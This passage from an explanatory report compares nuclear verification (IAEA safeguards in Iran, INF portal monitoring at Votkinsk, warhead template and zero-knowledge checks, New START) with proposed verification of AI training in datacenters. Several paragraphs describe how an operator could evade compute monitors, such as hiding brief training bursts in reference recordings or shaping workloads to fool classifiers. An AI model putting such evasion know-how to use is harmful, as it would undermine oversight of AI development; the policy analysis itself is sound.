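| Closing inventory, as measured | 108 kg |
| Unaccounted for | 3 kg |

The missing 3 kilograms may be measurement error. The IAEA expects a typical error of about 0.2 percent at enrichment plants, which is 1.4 kilograms for the 711 kilograms received. A gap of twice that size will occasionally appear even if no uranium has been diverted. At a plant fifty times larger, the same percentage is 71 kilograms. This is close to the significant quantity for low-enriched uranium, 75 kilograms of uranium-235, so a large plant's accounts can't provide enough assurance on their own.

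The accounts also do not cover undeclared uranium. If an operator secretly brings in a cylinder of uranium, enriches it and removes everything, the declared figures still balance.

### Inside the cascade hall

To detect secret production, inspectors need to see the centrifuges, whose design is both a trade secret and a proliferation risk. *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) reports that disagreements over access to sensitive areas delayed a standard approach for more than a decade. Six countries with centrifuge technology began the Hexapartite project in November 1980 with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate. They settled on "limited-frequency unannounced access" after two and a half years of study, according to *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* (Menzel, 1984).

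Under this arrangement, inspectors can enter the cascade hall a limited number of times a year, typically within two hours of asking, which is too little time for an operator to undo a major change to the piping. *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades* adds that the approach was meant to apply equally to every country with the technology. Equal treatment would matter to chipmakers and AI companies too, since each would worry about revealing more than its competitors do.

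Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths to collect the microscopic particles that small leaks of uranium gas leave behind. A laboratory can measure the enrichment of a single particle. In January 2023, an unannounced inspection at Fordow found two cascades connected differently from what Iran had declared. Swipe samples then contained particles enriched to 83.7 percent, although Iran had declared only 60 percent. Iran blamed unintended fluctuations, and the IAEA later said that its information was not inconsistent with this explanation. The particles alone couldn't show how much of the material Iran had made or whether it had made it deliberately.

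Between visits, the IAEA relies on cameras, on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container or valve, and in some plants on continuous enrichment monitors. A monitor on a pipe measures gamma rays from the uranium-235 inside and uses the gas's pressure and temperature to work out the total amount of uranium. The ratio of uranium-235 to total uranium gives the enrichment. The monitor measures the property that the rules restrict, and it doesn't need to reveal how the centrifuges work.

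How often inspectors visit depends on how quickly someone could use stolen material. The IAEA estimates the "conversion time" needed to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* notes that this excludes transport and assembling the device. The estimate is one to three weeks for highly enriched uranium in a pure compound, such as the gas in a centrifuge plant, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium, which needs more enrichment first. The IAEA (2022) sets its timeliness goals to match, at one month for unused highly enriched uranium and one year for low-enriched uranium.

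### What inspectors learned in Iran, and lost

The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's enrichment and gave inspectors much more access than ordinary safeguards do. The IAEA also monitored uranium ore concentrate and the production of centrifuge rotors. Between January 2016 and May 2019, it verified that Iran was carrying out its commitments. The IAEA puts the annual cost of this extra monitoring at €10.4 million in 2025 prices, far less than the cost of a large datacenter.

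The United States left the deal in May 2018. Iran began to drop its commitments a year later and stopped implementing them entirely in February 2021. In June 2022, it removed the cameras and other equipment that the IAEA had installed under the deal, including the continuous enrichment monitor. The agency says it will never be able to reconstruct how many centrifuges and rotors Iran made in the meantime.

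Ordinary inspections of the enrichment plants continued until June 2025. By then, Iran had 125 cascades with more than 20,000 centrifuges in three plants. The inspectors knew that Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent, since they visited regularly and Iran declared it. The verification worked in the sense that other governments learned what was happening, but it couldn't make Iran stop.

On June 12, the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations because of undeclared material and activities at several sites. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on June 22. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for safety, and Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

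The agency's last estimate of the stockpile, for June 13, 2025, was 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium. Of this, 440.9 kilograms had an enrichment of up to 60 percent, and the IAEA had verified all but 8 kilograms of that portion. In significant quantities, it comes to:

440.9 × 0.60 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6

This agrees with the estimate by the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, that the material could be enough for up to ten bombs (WDEF, *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*). A year later, the agency could provide no information on the stockpile's size, composition or location. In commercial satellite images, it had seen regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the material, but it couldn't tell what the vehicles were carrying.

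Further American and Israeli attacks began in February 2026. In September, the Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council, where Russia and China can veto any action, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The vote came 15 months after the finding of non-compliance. The Board had let five meetings pass without reporting Iran, to give it time to change course, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026).

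In late November, inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites. Their only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. The IAEA also didn't know where a fourth enrichment plant was, or whether it held any uranium. Iran had declared this plant the day before the first attacks, and inspectors had planned to visit it the day the attacks began, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). On November 29, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, ruled out inspections of facilities under threat or attack as long as the IAEA refused to condemn the strikes, according to *Iran’s nuclear chief* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state outlet.

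The war makes Iran an unusual case, but it shows that monitoring can't stop a country from openly refusing to cooperate, and an AI agreement would have the same limit. Shavit designed chip inspections for a "covert adversary", one that breaks the rules only if it can still appear to comply. Iran reduced its cooperation openly. Better instruments wouldn't have helped once Iran had removed them, and other governments then had to decide how to respond.

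### Where the comparison breaks down

Uranium doesn't vanish during enrichment, so every kilogram that enters a plant must still be there or have left. This lets inspectors notice a loss without knowing how it happened. Computation has no conserved material, and the closest equivalent is chip time. Baker and colleagues suggest rerunning declared work and checking whether the computing it used adds up to the total that power meters and other sensors indicate.

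That total is much harder to measure than a cylinder's weight. The 100,000-accelerator site from the first section has nine million accelerator-days in three months. If a verifier could account for them to within 0.2 percent, as in the uranium example, the uncertainty would be 18,000 accelerator-days, about a tenth of the 174,000 needed for the example training run. With a 10 percent error, the uncertainty would be 900,000 accelerator-days, enough for five such runs. Baker and colleagues describe it as an open research problem to predict how efficiently a given cluster should run a given workload and how much power that should take.

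Missing evidence is also harder to replace in a datacenter than at an enrichment plant. The Board's referral of Iran followed a long investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Inspectors could use such traces to discover past activity that nobody had recorded. A chip that has finished training and been wiped carries no comparable residue. Hashes, snapshots and recorded traffic can take its place, but only if the verifier has arranged for them in advance. If the records stop for three months, a returning inspector can count the chips but has no physical traces to show what they computed in that time.

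Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programs, staff interviews and intelligence work alongside the technical checks. These need little new technology and could expose past work at sites that kept no records, since people may remember it. How well they would work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are, and a state could tightly control both.

Two hours' notice works for a cascade hall because pipes are slow to change, but an operator can replace the software on a chip in seconds. Monthly inspections would also be too slow for some runs. All 100,000 accelerators together could finish the example run in under two days and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days, which is roughly the IAEA's deadline for highly enriched uranium. A verifier therefore needs continuous records even if inspectors visit only occasionally.

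The products also differ in that model weights can be copied. A country that takes 25 kilograms of uranium from a declared store leaves the store 25 kilograms short, and it can use that uranium in only one bomb. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, and Shavit warns that nobody may be able to detect the copying. Governments can also reverse enrichment by diluting the uranium, or reduce a stockpile by shipping it abroad, whereas deleting the declared copy of a forbidden model proves little about whether others exist. This makes it more important to catch a forbidden training run before it finishes.

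In some ways, though, computing is easier to check. A verifier with good records can rerun a sample of a computation to see whether a declaration was true, whereas inspectors can't enrich the same uranium again. Large training runs also use more electricity. At about 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU, enriching natural uranium into one significant quantity takes about 0.27 gigawatt-hours. Over a year, that averages 31 kilowatts, which a modest industrial building could draw without attracting attention. The example run on 2,000 H100s would use up to 2.9 gigawatt-hours, about ten times as much, in three months.

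Chips may also be easier to track than centrifuges. Iran made centrifuge parts in its own workshops, and when monitoring of those workshops ended, the IAEA permanently lost count of the machines. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so a country would find it much harder to build a secret supply. But a gap in a chip register could be just as permanent, because inspectors who later count the declared chips won't learn how many others left the factory unmonitored.

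## Missile factories and warheads: inspection that protects secrets

Uranium inspectors were eventually allowed short visits to the cascade halls, but American inspectors at Votkinsk, a Soviet missile factory near the Ural Mountains, had no right to enter the plant. For almost 13 years they stayed at the gate and checked what came out.

### The gate at Votkinsk

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987, banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, including the Soviet SS-20. The factory at Votkinsk had assembled SS-20s and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty permitted.

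The SS-20 and SS-25 missiles were hard to tell apart from outside. According to FAS's *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, part of an official American history, they had similar first stages and traveled in similar canisters and railcars. The main difference was that the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. The SS-20's second stage was 2.87 meters long and the SS-25's was 3.07 meters, so inspectors had to detect a 20-centimeter difference inside a sealed canister.

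The treaty let each side keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's plants, day and night, for up to 13 years. The first Americans reached Votkinsk in July 1988 and began patrolling its 4.7-kilometer perimeter. By that autumn, most of the staff were contractors. FAS counts 23 from Hughes Technical Services, including engineers, linguists and chefs, who worked under a few military officers. Phyllis Sanders, the team's nurse from 1991, recalled working 12-hour shifts in a small metal building full of monitoring equipment. Inspectors who wanted to leave their 2.5-acre compound had to ask a day ahead. A Soviet team did the same job at a former rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah.

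The inspectors concentrated on railcars large and heavy enough to hold a banned missile. They measured these by hand, and an X-ray machine called CargoScan was supposed to measure a missile's second stage through its canister. Eight times a year, they could pick a missile at random and have its canister opened.

The openings alone would have been a weak check. If the plant had shipped 80 missiles in a year and hidden SS-20s in four of the canisters, eight random openings would have had about a 35 percent chance of exposing at least one. CargoScan could check every missile, which is why the US government considered it critical.

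### The dispute over the scanner

CargoScan arrived much later than the inspectors. The two governments agreed on rules for it in December 1989, and the X-ray source was installed a month later. In late February 1990, Soviet officials raised concerns about X-ray safety, joint operating procedures and the storage of data on magnetic tape. The American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, replied that the December agreement already authorized the system.

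On March 1, a railcar carrying a missile left the plant, and the Soviet side refused to let it go through the scanner. Both sides agreed to keep it in a building in the American compound, under constant watch, while their governments discussed the problem. According to FAS, Soviet officials announced on March 9 that they were taking it away. The inspectors had the missile's canister opened and looked inside, but two more missiles left that day after only manual checks.

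Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from both countries then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes that addressed the Soviet concerns but kept CargoScan effective. The scanner was working by the end of March, 21 months after the first inspectors arrived.

INF inspections ended on schedule in May 2001. By then the United States had carried out 851 inspections of all kinds, and the Soviet Union and its successors had carried out 540 (U.S. State Department, *Fact Sheet*, 2001). An American team stayed at Votkinsk under START, a separate treaty on long-range weapons (Arms Control Association, *Officials Mark End of INF Treaty Inspections*, 2001).

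The ban had no end date, so it outlasted the inspections. When the United States later accused Russia of breaking the ban with a new cruise missile, the 9M729, the treaty no longer gave inspectors a right to look. Russia said the missile's range was too short for the treaty to apply and refused an American inspection, according to Reuters' *Russia Says it Won't Let U.S. Inspect Missile* (2018). The United States withdrew, and the treaty ended on August 2, 2019.

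### Missiles and data at the boundary

Taps at a datacenter's edge would work on the same principle as the gate at Votkinsk. Inspectors check what crosses the boundary but not what stays inside, so the owner can keep most of its secrets.

The approach works better for missiles than for models. An army can't use a missile until it leaves the factory, but an operator can train a model and use it in the same building. If the operator uses the model to help design its successor, very little has to enter or leave the building.

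Inspectors at Votkinsk could also ignore any vehicle too small to hold a missile. But a datacenter operator could send a model out in small fragments, so the taps have to record everything.

The dispute over CargoScan could easily recur with a datacenter tap. Soviet officials had to approve the scanner's technical documents, equipment and procedures before anyone could use it, and a datacenter operator would want the same right of approval over a tap. While the inspectors at Votkinsk waited for approval, they could still use tape measures and open canisters. A datacenter inspector without a working tap would have no equally simple fallback.

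### Attributes and templates

CargoScan measured missiles, not the warheads on them. US-Russian treaties counted warheads through the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry them, as Yan and Glaser explain in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*. This method doesn't cover warheads in storage and can't confirm that a country has dismantled one. The country could hand over a fake and keep the real warhead, but letting inspectors examine a warhead closely enough to tell the difference would reveal its design.

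Researchers have developed two kinds of test for this. An attribute check asks whether an object has properties that both sides have agreed on. Russian scientists built one such system, called AVNG, with support from two American laboratories. It asks three questions:

- Does the object contain plutonium?
- Is there more than 2 kilograms of it?
- Is the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1, as in weapons material?

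A plain 3-kilogram lump of weapons-grade plutonium would pass all three checks. Stricter checks would make a fake harder to build but would also reveal more about real warheads. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) points out that the attributes may themselves be sensitive.

A template check tests whether an object matches a reference item. The best-known system is TRIS, from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. It records the gamma rays an object gives off and compares them with a stored recording of a genuine item. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) notes that TRIS needs only 16 numbers, one for each band of gamma-ray energy. In tests at Pantex, an American nuclear weapons plant, TRIS reliably identified various types of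 weapons and components.

Yan and Glaser report that experts generally consider templates harder to cheat than attributes. The difficulty is making sure that the reference item, often called the "golden warhead", is real, because if it is a fake, every matching fake will pass. The usual proposal is to let inspectors choose it at random from missiles on active duty, since a country that put fakes on those missiles would weaken its own deterrent. Both sides then have to protect the template between inspections, because it contains design information.

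### Showing only yes or no

Both kinds of test collect secret data, so designers put an information barrier between the instrument and the inspector. The barrier is a layer of electronics or software that analyzes the measurement and shows only whether the object passed. In August 2000, American scientists demonstrated such a system to Russian officials at Los Alamos. It checked six attributes of a plutonium object and reported yes or no for each.

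Both sides have to trust the barrier. The owner worries that it will leak data, and the inspector worries that someone has rigged it to give a passing result. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) explains that the barrier may contain chips with millions of components about 50 nanometers across, far too small for X-ray imaging to resolve. One American team bought ordinary commercial parts without telling the seller what they were for and picked among them at random. Other researchers have proposed using computers from the 1980s, whose circuits are large enough to examine.

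### The zero-knowledge proposal

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston suggested a way to avoid ever recording the secret. They borrowed the idea from the mathematical proofs described in the section on edge traffic, which show a claim is true without revealing anything else.

The inspector fires neutrons through a warhead at an array of detectors. Thick or dense parts block more neutrons, so the counts would normally form an image of the inside. To prevent this, the owner secretly loads each detector beforehand with the "negative" of the reference warhead's image:

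preloaded count + neutrons that get through = the same total everywhere

Suppose the total is 5,000 counts, and 1,200 neutrons reach one detector through the reference warhead. The owner preloads that detector with 3,800 counts. A genuine warhead brings every detector to about 5,000, so the inspector sees a blank image. If a fake let 1,500 neutrons through at that spot, the detector would read 5,300. Random variation is only about 70 counts, so the fake would stand out.

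The owner could try to cheat by preloading a different negative that matches the fake. But the owner prepares two arrays, and the inspector decides at random which one goes behind the reference item and which behind the test item. A negative made for the fake has a 50 percent chance of ending up behind the reference, where it produces a visible image. After *n* rounds, the chance of catching the owner is:

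1 − (1/2)ⁿ

That is 97 percent after five rounds, though Glaser (2015) gives 95 percent in his slides. The test still depends on a genuine reference item.

The 2014 results came from simulations. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) demonstrated the principle in a physical experiment. Later work focused on isotopes, because a fake made of depleted uranium could have the same shape and almost the same weight as a part made of weapons-grade uranium.

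In May 2026, Kowitt and colleagues tested a new kind of barrier on this problem. Each uranium isotope absorbs neutrons of particular energies, and slower neutrons arrive later, so the number arriving in a chosen time window indicates which isotope is present. Their circuit counts neutrons in two agreed windows and discards everything else. It has about 500 parts, each large enough to X-ray or take apart, and only 15 of them carry the raw signal. A uranium foil of secret thickness sits in the beam, so the inspector can't work out the object's composition from the counts.

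Kowitt and colleagues used plates of highly enriched uranium as the golden warhead. Repeated measurements of these plates agreed, and plates of depleted uranium gave a different result. The researchers acknowledge that someone could still tamper with a part before delivery, and they haven't worked out how to certify the detector, the cables or the power supply.

### Classifiers and signatures

Power-based methods for datacenters divide similarly. A workload classifier resembles an attribute check because it looks for general properties that distinguish training from other work. An operator who knows those properties can design training that lacks them, much as a country could build a fake warhead with the right amount of plutonium. The signature check resembles a template because the verifier records a chip's power draw during declared work and later checks whether the chip's power draw still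 matches.

Yan and Glaser describe a consensus that templates suit many identical items, while attributes suit items that differ but share some features. The same advice may apply to datacenters. Thousands of chips serving the same model would be good candidates for a signature check. A site that constantly changes jobs would need so many signatures that a classifier might be more practical, despite its weaknesses.

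The reference is probably harder to trust in a datacenter. A deployed warhead is likely to be genuine because its owner needs it to work, but a chip that is serving customers can run hidden training at the same time. In Kimpson's experiment, adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of reference recordings made the monitor miss one disguised run completely. Choosing a chip at random would help only if the operator didn't know when it would be recorded.

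Workloads also change faster than warheads. One template could serve for every warhead of a given type, but a new model or software update could make a workload's signature out of date within weeks.

The sealed facility in Cankaya's scheme serves as an information barrier, but it has to run large AI models, which a circuit of 500 parts can't do. A circuit that simple might work for a power meter. The tracker that looks for training's rhythm needs only two readings a second, and a device that released readings only at that rate could be simple enough for both sides to examine.

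### Decades of development, no treaty

Yan and Glaser's review gives the history of the main warhead systems.

| System | Type of check | Dates | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIVET (US) | Template | 1988 to 1991 | Field trials in the 1990s |
| TRIS (US) | Template | 1999 to 2001 | Tests on weapons and components at Pantex |
| AMS/IB (US) | Six attributes | 2000 | Demonstration for Russian officials |
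| AVNG (Russia) | Three attributes | Begun between 1996 and 2002 | Demonstration for a US-Russian audience in 2009 |
| INPC system (China) | Six attributes | 2011 | Completed system |

None of these systems seems to have checked a warhead under a treaty. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) says that fear of leaks has prevented practical use for more than fifty years. The United States has used a predecessor of TRIS at Pantex since 1994, but only to check its own plutonium components. Attribute checks came close to international use at Mayak, a Russian storage site for plutonium from weapons. Russia then decided to store only plutonium already converted into unclassified forms, so inspectors could no longer confirm that it came from warheads.

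Inspection at Votkinsk was set up much faster. Inspectors were at the gate seven months after the leaders signed the treaty, and the scanner was working 21 months after that. The technology was simpler, and the two governments had already agreed to use it. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programs and attempts to break the AI tools, so that governments have tested options when they consider an agreement. The experience with the warhead systems suggests that a successful demonstration may not persuade governments to use the tools.

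### Inspections after New START

Treaties instead used covers to protect warhead secrets. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited deployed long-range weapons. Inspectors could choose a missile at short notice and check how many warheads it carried. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the host could cover the warheads to hide their design as long as inspectors could still count them.

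The treaty allowed 18 inspections a year, but the two countries suspended them in 2020 because of COVID-19 and did not resume them before it expired. In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation in inspections and data exchanges, citing American support for Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. Russia said it would still respect the treaty's limits, but this became hard to confirm without inspections. FAS's *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024.

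New START expired on February 5, 2026. Russia had offered to keep to its limits for another year, without verification, but the United States never formally replied (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Neither country now has a legally binding limit on its deployed long-range nuclear weapons or a right under the treaty to inspect the other's. Russia said in February that it would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

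President Trump wants a new nuclear arms treaty that includes China. China has less reason to accept limits, since it has just over 600 warheads and the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). The three presidents met in Shenzhen on November 19 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps toward limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Negotiations on a successor to New START had not begun by December.
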